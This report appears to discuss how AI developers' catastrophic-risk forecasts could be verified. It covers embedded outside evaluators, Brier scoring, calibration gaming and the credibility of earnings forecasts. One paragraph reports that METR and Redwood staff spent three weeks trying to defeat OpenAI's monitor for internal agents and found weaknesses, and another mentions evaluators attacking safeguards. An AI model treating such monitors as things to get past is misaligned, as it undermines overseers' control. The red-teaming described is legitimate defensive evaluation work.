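Developers have made more progress with human evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could read internal documents, question staff and observe a model's development.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators want this. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test would not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also reveals little about how well the company monitors its internal agents. Apollo, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, was preparing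 to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the outcome.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

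OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors for what it called a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms were less demanding.

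According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. METR also published, on 20 October and 5 November, reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

An earlier review by METR (2026) is useful evidence that developers will revise a risk argument under outside scrutiny. METR examined the argument in Anthropic's February risk report about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The arguments under review were mostly verbal, however.

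Embedded evaluators could check a numerical forecast by testing the assumptions behind it. Suppose a developer forecasts a 0.3% chance per year that someone will use its model to start an epidemic. It assumes that 1,000 people a year will try, that 1% of them will get past the safeguards, and that each of those will have a 0.03% chance of success. Evaluators can't easily estimate how many people will try, but they can test the safeguards by attacking them. If 5% of realistic attempts get through instead of 1%, the forecast should rise to 1.5%. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a roughly similar approach, in which evaluators publicly confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Evaluators could also publish their own forecast, which would be more credible than the developer's because they don't sell the model.

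Evaluators still depend on the developer in other ways. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the scheme is voluntary and that the companies have considerable control over what evaluators see, which risks they study and what they publish. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings.

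Financial ties can also make an evaluator less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, several evaluators objected to embedding anyone who does other substantial business with the company being assessed. METR is less exposed to this problem because it has other funding; it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

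Formal access also does little to help evaluators if staff are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly. A contract could help by listing what staff may discuss with evaluators and protecting those who do.

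Leading developers have begun to use only one of these four arrangements, embedded evaluators, and a government could combine the others with it. For example, the embedded evaluators could hold the readable copies of sealed forecasts, or check that an AI evaluator was receiving complete records. The table compares all four.

| Arrangement | Whose judgement | What it reveals | Which distortion remains |
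|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-serum survey that sets insurance fees | Mostly independent experts, with some developers | How many respondents choose each level of risk | Developers can gain by overstating rivals' risk or by all understating it, and unique knowledge earns no reward |
| AI evaluators with read-only access | Several AI systems, supplemented by superforecasters | Probabilities, with explanations for regulators only | Staff can avoid writing things down or running tests |
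| Sealed forecasts | The developer | Nothing at first, then the original number | The developer can still shade for its later audience, or open only its best forecasts if the rules allow |
| Embedded human evaluators | Outside experts | Published assessments, without confidential details | The company controls access and sometimes pays the evaluators |

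## Testing a forecasting record when the event is rare

Embedded evaluators can attack a developer's safeguards and correct a forecast that was based on overestimating them. To learn whether the developer forecasts well in general, they would need its track record, but a record of forecasts about catastrophes includes almost no catastrophes. A year without one fits a forecast of 0.1% about as well as a forecast of 5%.

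### How many quiet forecasts it takes

If the true chance of an event is *p* per forecast, the chance of seeing no event in *n* independent forecasts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis that gives the observed result less than a 5% chance. Rejecting a true rate of 5% therefore takes at least 59 forecasts without an event, the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is below 0.05. For small rates, the required number is about 3/*p*, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 forecasts.

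A developer that answered twice a year on the four risks in the EU Code would make eight forecasts a year.

| True rate per forecast | Forecasts without an event needed to reject it | Years at eight forecasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 7 |
| 1.5% | 199 | 25 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 125 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 374 |

These waits are underestimates, because they assume that each forecast covers a separate six months. If each one looks a year ahead, consecutive forecasts overlap by six months, and a single epidemic in the overlap would count against both. Only four forecasts a year then cover separate periods, which doubles the wait to about 15 years for a rate of 5% and almost 750 for 0.1%. The four risks are also correlated, since a model that turns out unexpectedly good at hacking may also be harder to control. Adding other developers' forecasts is of limited help, because they would all be forecasting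 the same epidemic.

A catastrophe would be much more informative than a quiet period, so nearly all the evidence would arrive with the event that the forecasts should have helped to prevent. With the experts' two figures for an epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5%, one epidemic multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by five. One quiet period multiplies them by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988, so it would take 133 quiet periods to cancel one epidemic.

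Until an epidemic occurs, the record favours whoever forecasts the lowest risk. If the true rate is 1.5% and one developer forecasts 1.5% while another forecasts 0.3%, the second gets the better Brier score in every period without an epidemic. With eight independent forecasts a year, the second developer still has a 30% chance of leading after ten years.

Banks have the same problem even though they have far more data. Each day a bank may forecast the loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) examines forecasters who understate the danger by submitting a smaller loss, which they should expect to exceed on 2% to 3.5% of days. In small samples, a standard comparison of forecasting scores has very little power to detect them, while forecasters who overstate the danger are much easier to detect. Losses exceed even an understated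 forecast too rarely for a year of data to identify it reliably. In 250 trading days, an honest forecaster should expect losses to exceed the forecast 2.5 times, and one who submits the 2% figure should expect five. But about one honest forecaster in nine would have five or more in a year through bad luck.

### Questions that resolve soon enough

Validation questions test a developer on events that happen often, which avoids the wait for a rare one. Abaluck's examples include release dates, benchmark results, signs that a model can copy itself without help, and persuasion tests, such as whether the model can get people to exercise today or, with a fixed budget, to buy a product.

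Benchmark results of unreleased models are probably the best starting point. A developer can forecast dozens of them before a training run ends, the results are known within months, and an outside tester can repeat the tests later. Security incidents are closer to harm, but the number recorded depends on how hard the company looks. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach, and a forecast of "no incidents this quarter" would have looked correct in the meantime. Dates for reaching risk tiers match what the EU Code already requires, but they come up only a few times a year and the developer defines the tiers.

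The number of questions needed depends on how much better the developer is than its competition. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 resolved yes-or-no forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's. Halving the advantage quadruples the number. In the earlier example of a hundred test questions, the developer's early results were 0.04 better than the outsider's. Detecting that advantage would take about ninety questions if the scores varied as much as in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's calculation. A developer with useful private information could therefore demonstrate it within a year.

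*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for forecasters in general. It calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of how accurate each type of forecaster has been.

Some dangerous behaviour is rare in any one conversation but common across all of a model's users, so forecasts of it can be tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to make such forecasts from a small test. Researchers estimate how likely the model is to give an unwanted answer to each test query, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to the worst queries that a much larger group of users would send. The method could predict the share of especially bad queries even when none had appeared in the test. For example, a type of query that makes up one in 100,000 queries would probably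 be absent from a test of 1,000, but would appear about a hundred times in ten million. A developer could publish a forecast before releasing a model and check it within days of the release.

These forecasts were about the probability that certain keywords would appear in a model's answers. To cause harm, a bad answer still has to reach someone who wants to use it and can.

### Whether the skill carries over

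The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to connect short-run accuracy with beliefs about catastrophe, ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They forecast short-run questions and the chance of disaster decades ahead, argued in teams, and could earn money by persuading one another. For questions that nobody could settle in time, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

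The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years) and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI. Few people changed their minds, despite months of argument and financial incentives.

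By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
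| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. Multiplying each group's four probabilities, as if the results were independent, makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That ratio greatly exaggerates the evidence, because a single misjudgement about how fast language models would improve could explain all four misses. The average probabilities, 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters, differ by a factor of only 2.5.

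The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both had been too optimistic about green technology. Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants couldn't beat a rule that always predicted no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who always says "no" does well on such questions but will miss any disaster that does happen.

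The institute also found that the most accurate participants did not hold distinctive views about long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to find the right risk estimate by asking the best short-run forecasters. But 38 questions, some with obvious answers, measure skill imprecisely, which would hide a modest relationship. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

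A developer's record probably supports some parts of its forecast more than others. Benchmark questions test what the developer knows about its model's abilities, and simulated attacks test what it knows about its safeguards. Neither tests what it knows about terrorists. If a developer had accurately predicted its last three models' biology scores, that would be a reason to trust its forecast of the fourth model's abilities, but not its estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic.

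A developer's honesty may carry over to forecasts of catastrophe even less well than its skill. It loses little by admitting that its next model will score 70% on a virology test, and it might even like the publicity. It could lose billions of dollars by admitting a 2% chance of disaster. An excellent record on questions where the company has little to lose is therefore weak evidence that it would report a risk of disaster honestly.

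### Faking a good record

A developer that picks its own questions can improve its average score without getting better at forecasting. Suppose it answers 100 hard questions with 50% each, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. It then adds 900 easy questions, such as whether a large competitor will go bankrupt this month, and answers 1% to each. If none of these events happens, its average score improves to 0.025. Comparing the developer with another forecaster on the same questions corrects for this. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract each forecaster's Brier score from the market price's score, so a forecaster who copies the market earns zero however easy the questions are.

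A developer can also make its record look better calibrated by leaving out failed forecasts. If twelve of its twenty 80% forecasts come true, it is poorly calibrated. But if it omits five of the eight failures, its record shows twelve out of fifteen, which is exactly 80%. An independent register of forecasts would prevent this, as it would for sealed forecasts. It wouldn't stop a developer from changing an outcome to suit its forecast, for instance by rushing a release.

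Calibration is a weak test even when nobody hides anything. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra studied forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the events, such as whether it rains each day. The opponent can prevent a forecaster with a fixed method from being calibrated by making it rain whenever the method gives rain less than a 50% chance and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated in the long run whatever happens, without knowing anything about the weather.

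One forecasting method tracks how often the event has followed each probability it has forecast. Suppose it has rained after 35% of the method's 30% forecasts and 36% of its 40% forecasts. The 30% forecasts have been too low and the 40% forecasts too high, so the method picks between 30% and 40% at random for its next forecast, with odds that make the errors tend to cancel. A developer could forecast security incidents this way and achieve perfect calibration in the long run while ignoring its own test results.

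Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score, which is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

Both scores are based on groups of questions that received the same forecast. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, so it is low when a forecaster has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. In the hundred-question example, both forecasters had a calibration score of zero. The outsider put all the questions in one group, with a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The developer had a group of twenty with a variance of 0.25 and a group of eighty with a variance of zero, which average 0.05 across the hundred questions. The developer's whole advantage came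 from refinement, which a forecaster can't achieve without knowledge.

The same paper gives a way to correct miscalibrated forecasts. If incidents have followed a developer's 1% forecasts 4% of the time, a regulator can read its next 1% as 4%. Foster and Hart prove that correcting forecasts this way as they arrive removes the calibration error from the long-run Brier score without losing the forecaster's expertise. The correction would undo consistent shading on validation questions, but not shading confined to the catastrophe forecast, because there are no past catastrophes to compare that forecast with.

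Testing two forecasters against each other also exposes an ignorant one. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a "cross-calibration" test, which groups questions by the combination of forecasts the experts gave and checks each expert's calibration within each group. The outsider who said 10% to all hundred questions passes an ordinary calibration test, but fails this one because half the answers were yes on the twenty questions where the developer said 50%. Feinberg and Stewart, who proposed the test, showed that a true expert is sure to pass it whatever the others do. For a single expert, *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that calibration tests have essentially no capacity to reject a strategic forecaster, but that a test that resists manipulation exists.

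An informed developer can also cheat by blurring what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who has a stake in what her audience does. The audience believes her only while her forecasts stay calibrated, meaning that each figure she announces is right on average. In the paper's example, the true chance of rain each day is either 80% or 20%. An expert who mixes some of the high days with some of the low ones and announces 60% or 40% still passes, while one who exaggerates to 100% and 0% fails. In general, the expert can merge high and low forecasts in any way that keeps them calibrated.

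A developer could profit from this. Suppose half of its models have a 2% monthly chance of a serious security incident, the other half have a 10% chance, and a regulator requires expensive protections at 8%. The developer announces 6% for every model. Incidents follow 6% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and it never pays for the protections. Its Brier score would be 0.0564, slightly worse than the 0.0548 for honest forecasts. An embedded evaluator who had seen the same tests and published the honest figures would need about 370 forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the developer.

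Jain and Perchet show that, in this setting, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as they would under any single fixed policy. The regulator in the example loses only the chance to do better by treating the dangerous models differently.

### How developers' own forecasts turned out

Developers have published few forecasts that anyone could score, and the most precise are among the oldest. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, described predictions made before the model finished training. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Both predictions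 were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

This was real forecasting, with numbers that could have proved wrong. But OpenAI graded itself, showed detailed results for only one of six groups of problems, and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. It planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training later large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. The safety framework OpenAI was using in November 2025 contained no dated capability forecast. If the company has registered other forecasts privately, the public can't grade them.

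Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a bolder forecast in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026. If a leading AI developer was at that level fourteen months after the forecast, AI was almost certainly not writing 90% of the world's code in September 2025. Amodei's timing was therefore wrong if he meant all the world's code. He was right about the direction, since Claude's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and a forecast that it would stay there would have been much further off.

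His forecast also didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it, which are two of the five parts in Abaluck's template. He gave no probability either, so the Brier score of the six-month claim depends on how sure he was. It is 0.81 if he was 90% sure and 0.09 if he was 30% sure.

OpenAI set a clearer date for its goal of building an automated AI research intern. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that the company aimed to have one by September 2026, and added that it might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

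A sceptic could call that a failure, while an enthusiast could call it a success because human interns also need help. The outcome is hard to judge because OpenAI set the goal, ran the measurements and announced the result. Companies also work towards their goals, so meeting one shows good planning as much as good forecasting. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is still open, so an outside body could agree on a test with OpenAI now, before anyone knows which definition would be convenient.

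OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra came closest to a forecast of danger. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model would reach the critical level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, so the public got more than three weeks' notice. In the meantime OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, which makes the warning more believable.

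However, "cannot rule out" could hardly have been wrong as a forecast. Someone could say it while believing the event had a 5% chance or an 80% chance. Once the event occurred, a 5% forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.90 and an 80% forecast would earn 0.04, where lower is better. If OpenAI had published its probability in August, outsiders would know whether its staff had expected the result or had merely been careful. The finding also concerned a capability, so it doesn't show how likely actual harm is.

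### Outside panels and AI forecasters

Outsiders have more extensive forecasting records, which show a tendency to underestimate AI progress. From 2021 to 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. AI researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

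Panels have tended to underestimate models' scores, but in the laboratory trial with novices they overestimated what people could do with the models. Estimates of catastrophic risk require both kinds of judgement, so raising every forecast about AI to correct for the underestimates would be a mistake.

AI systems are becoming serious competition for these panels. On ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096 in 2024 and the general public about 0.121 (lower is better). According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, the best AI models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on market questions. Abaluck's 2026 comparison had a similar result.

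Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable to AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that Metaculus's main comparison leaves out systems that add a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through a long research process. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* estimates that models gain about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, and that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress. On that basis, Astral Codex Ten put the best systems at about 31 points in July 2026, compared with 36 for professional forecasters, and expected the gap to close in about six months. An AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two humans, but had dropped to about fortieth partway through the summer contest, so one season's ranking involves a lot of luck.

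Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that such comparisons overstate AI models' skill relative to human forecasters. AI developers now know the types of question and can train for them, some models copy the market prices they receive, and the superforecasters in the original study worked alone under time pressure. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but these objections are reasonable and other researchers can check them.

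Cheap AI forecasts would be valuable even if they never improved. One system answered a question about the common cold for Astral Codex Ten in five minutes for $8. It gave 7%, while a second system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. A regulator could buy such a forecast for every validation question that a developer answers. The AI system would use only public information, so a developer that consistently beat it would show that its private information was useful and that it was reporting at least some of that information.

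The systems are less convincing on strange, distant events. When the blog's author asked two of them about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, they gave 1% and 2.2%. He has allies working for such a treaty, and he decided that the systems weren't good at questions like this. He admits that this looks bad, but he may be right, since a record on elections and wars is weak evidence of how well a system can forecast an event of that kind.

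### Whether governments should use such probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this doubt to everyone who forecasts human extinction from AI. They consider how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. Car insurers can count past accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can use thousands of small impacts and the laws of physics to estimate how often large asteroids should hit, but no comparable theory covers future technology and politics. Forecasters are left to rely on judgement, and they disagree enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

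They also argue that a track record can't show who is right. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate that the exact forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

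The figure of a trillion questions applies when the two forecasters answer different questions, because luck in the questions then hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough to tell them apart by Brier score. Only about 800 of those would have a true probability below 1%, where the two forecasters disagree. This is a much smaller number but still impractical, since a developer that answered eight such low-probability questions a year would need a century.

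The estimate also depends on how the question is asked. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a public survey that accompanied the tournament produced estimates of extinction risk a million times lower when it asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but that nobody had tested this.

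Defenders of these forecasts answer that governments can't avoid making them. An official who calls a risk "negligible" and does nothing has also made an estimate, but one that nobody can check. Uniqueness is also a matter of degree. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had no close precedent, yet the Metaculus estimate rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion began. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk.

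That last reply weakens their claim about restrictions but doesn't offer a better number. Their strongest point is about legitimacy. A government that stops a company from releasing a product owes people an explanation they can examine, and citing a 3% estimate from good forecasters doesn't give them one.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tournament forecasters had no special knowledge or evidence. A developer is in a better position because it has some, and it could publish the assumptions behind its forecast so that evaluators can test them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out underestimates because people in 2024 were citing high numbers to justify restrictions, but underestimation is at least as great a worry with a company's own forecast. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are meaningful. They agreed with a 96% Metaculus forecast of "human-machine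 intelligence parity" by 2040 only because its definition relied on exam questions, which they consider a poor guide to real-world effects.

The legal definitions of catastrophe also include events far less severe than extinction. Cyberattacks have already caused more than $1 billion of damage, so a developer forecasting another can count past cases and test defences. It could justify an estimate of that risk long before it could justify one for human extinction.

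## Whether a good record would serve the company

A developer could build a forecasting record on benchmark scores, tests of its safeguards and security incidents within a few years. It would bear the legal and commercial costs of publishing from the first forecast, but any benefit would come only after outsiders had checked enough of its forecasts to trust the next one. The value of that trust depends on who would reward it, and on whether the developer would stay honest when an honest forecast was bad for business and its good record made a false one easier to believe.

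### What the company could gain

The most direct reward for a good record would be cheaper insurance. Suppose an insurer covers a developer against a $1 billion loss and thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. It expects to pay out $10 million a year, so it must charge at least that. If it trusted the developer's forecast, it could charge $5 million to a developer at 0.5% and $15 million to one at 1.5%. The safer developer would then save $5 million a year, while the riskier one would pay $5 million more. Both might save a little if the insurer stopped charging extra for its uncertainty.

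Trout's proposed government programme would give a small discount to developers that have answered the last several surveys, regardless of how good their answers were.

A trusted company might also raise money more cheaply. *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller, 2009) reviews research on companies' profit forecasts. In one of the studies, Coller and Yohn measured the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a company's shares. The gap widened for up to two days after a forecast, then narrowed and stayed narrower until the company announced its actual profit. A narrower gap makes shares cheaper to trade, so investors should accept a slightly lower return on them.

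Miller also argues that managers who don't forecast leave an information gap for outsiders to fill. At AI developers, employees are already filling it. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, then put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A company with a published forecast and a good record could at least show where it disagreed with its own staff. It is less clear that this would keep worried employees, since the researcher left Anthropic even though it had come closer than its main competitors to publishing a risk forecast.

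Regulators could reward accurate forecasts with lighter oversight. The EU Code already suggests this by listing the accuracy of past assessments among the factors a developer's safety margin should reflect. Regulators could also use forecast records to decide whom to inspect first. An official with time to inspect only three of ten models could start with the developers whose past forecasts had most often been too low.

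A good record would matter most when a developer says that a model is safe. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. One developer warns about 16 of the 20, and wrongly about 8 of the 80 safe ones. It reassures people about the other 76 models, of which 4 are dangerous, so its reassurances are wrong about 5% of the time. A second developer warns about only 2 of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones. It reassures people about 98 models, of which 18 are dangerous, so its reassurances are wrong about 18% of the time. The first developer's reassurances are more credible because it warns more readily, which also leads to its eight false alarms.

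The same credibility could help a developer that asks its competitors to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes the problem of rivals that are too far behind to verify a warning themselves. Those rivals could look up how the developer's earlier warnings had turned out.

### What accurate managers get

The best evidence on whether a good forecasting record benefits a company comes from forecasts of company profits. Managers of listed companies often announce how much they expect their company to earn per share in the coming quarter or year. These forecasts are voluntary and unaudited, and managers may gain by slanting them. Investors find out within months how accurate the forecasts were.

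Williams (1996) compared the accuracy of managers' earlier forecasts with analysts' responses to the next one. *Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014) summarises this line of research as showing that more accurate managers have more influence on analysts and share prices. *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts* (Hutton and Stocken, 2021) reports a similar result for investors. According to Miller's account of an early version of that paper, investors respond more strongly to firms that have forecast accurately and often. Firms with strong reputations can move their share price even with an extreme forecast. When such a firm announces its actual profit, investors often don't react, because they have already acted on the forecast.

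Ng, Tuna and Verdi (2013), in *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News*, measured the effect using 23,822 forecasts from 1996 to 2008. They compared each forecast with what analysts expected and sorted the surprises into fifths. In the three days around the forecast, shares in the fifth with the worst news fell 10.9% relative to companies of similar size, and those in the fifth with the best news rose 3.8%. The researchers then scored each firm by the average error of all its earlier forecasts. The gap between the reactions to the best and worst news was 3.05 percentage points wider for the most accurate firms than for the least accurate.

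A good record could also hurt the company. A wider gap between the effects of good and bad news may mean that good news helps a trusted firm more, that bad news hurts it more, or both. If the same holds for AI, a trusted developer would gain more from a forecast of 0.3% and lose more from one of 3%. A developer that expects its forecasts to get worse would then have a reason not to build a record.

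Investors also seem to distrust unproven managers too much. Over the three months after the forecast, shares in the best-news group gained another 3.65% and those in the worst-news group lost another 0.95%, as if some investors had waited for confirmation. This delayed movement was about 3 percentage points smaller for firms with accurate records. Ng and colleagues give the example of a firm that correctly forecasts a profit of 10 cents a share when investors expect 5. If investors only half-believe the forecast and raise their estimate to 7, they make up the rest when the firm reports its profit. People might discount a true warning from a developer without a record in the same way. Investors can correct their mistake within a few months, but a warning of catastrophe might not be confirmed until the catastrophe happens.

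Being predictable may matter more than being accurate. Hilary and colleagues describe one manager whose forecasts are always 3 cents too low and another whose forecasts are 1 cent too low half the time and 1 cent too high the rest. The second is more accurate, but investors can add 3 cents to the first manager's forecast and get the exact result.

They tested this on 6,813 quarterly forecasts from 2002 to 2010. They called a chief executive consistent if the executive's forecast errors had varied less than analysts' errors over the previous two years. The correlation between the news in a forecast and the share price reaction was 0.31 for consistent executives and 0.17 for the others. When they divided the executives by accuracy instead, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.28, a difference that could easily be chance. When they included both qualities in the same analysis, accuracy usually lost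 statistical significance.

A developer that always predicted its models' biology scores 5 points too low could therefore still be very useful to a regulator, who would learn to add 5. Other readers might be less forgiving of the error. Institutional investors and experienced analysts responded more to consistency, while small investors and inexperienced analysts responded more to accuracy.

All these results are correlations. A company with steady sales is easy to forecast, and investors may trust its managers because of the steady sales. Managers also choose whether to forecast, so the companies that forecast may be the ones that benefit from it. Miller reports that firms with more independent boards forecast more accurately and get a stronger response, so good governance may produce both.

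### Where the parallel breaks down

Managers can build a reputation for forecasting profits because they get a new result every quarter. Hilary and colleagues required at least six forecasts in two years from the same chief executive, and discarded more than 11,000 observations that fell short. Testing a developer's forecasts of catastrophe comparably would take decades, and the company would probably have changed its chief executive several times by then.

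Investors can also rely on the profit figure they compare a forecast with, because auditors have examined it. In Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Stocken advises managers to earn trust by reconciling each forecast with the audited figure. An auditor can't examine a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The nearest equivalent for a developer is probably a forecast of how many attacks will get past its safeguards, which an embedded evaluator could check against the actual number.

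Even frequent, audited results don't stop managers from slanting their forecasts. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that managers do so to suit their incentives when investors would find the bias harder to detect. The published version, which Hilary and colleagues quote, concluded that "extant market forces are insufficient to deter managers from offering self-serving forecasts". Nobody can detect a slanted forecast of human extinction, so market forces should deter one even less.

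Miller cites a study by Koch in which managers of financially distressed firms made overly optimistic forecasts, and analysts responded by ignoring their good news. A developer that was running out of money or falling behind its competitors would also be tempted to make optimistic forecasts, and outsiders would be wise to ignore its good news too. Managers can also adjust the outcome to match their forecasts. Another study in Miller's review, by Kasznik, found that managers who had issued a forecast were likely to use accounting choices to bring reported profit into line with it.

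Bad news deserves some suspicion as well. Investors tend to treat it as credible because managers seem to have no reason to invent it. Rogers and Stocken found that investors initially allowed for bias in good news but not in bad news. Stocken warns that managers are just as likely to slant bad news. People who assume a developer's warning is sincere because it makes the product sound dangerous could be making the same mistake.

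According to Miller, companies that announced they would stop giving quarterly profit forecasts generally did so after poor results. Analysts' forecasts then became less accurate and varied more. A second study found that such companies didn't invest more in the long term, although critics of quarterly forecasts had hoped they would, and that they generally cut back on other information too. If an AI developer published risk forecasts for three years and then stopped, outsiders should suspect that the fourth forecast was worrying.

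### What a reputation is worth

The economist Joel Sobel helped to develop the cheap-talk model of a biased adviser. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines repeated dealings in which one side is unsure of the other's motives. A person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and this credibility can support a long relationship without a binding contract. But in some situations an adviser gains more by exploiting a good reputation than by keeping it, and an adviser who always meant to cheat has good reason to behave well until such a situation arises.

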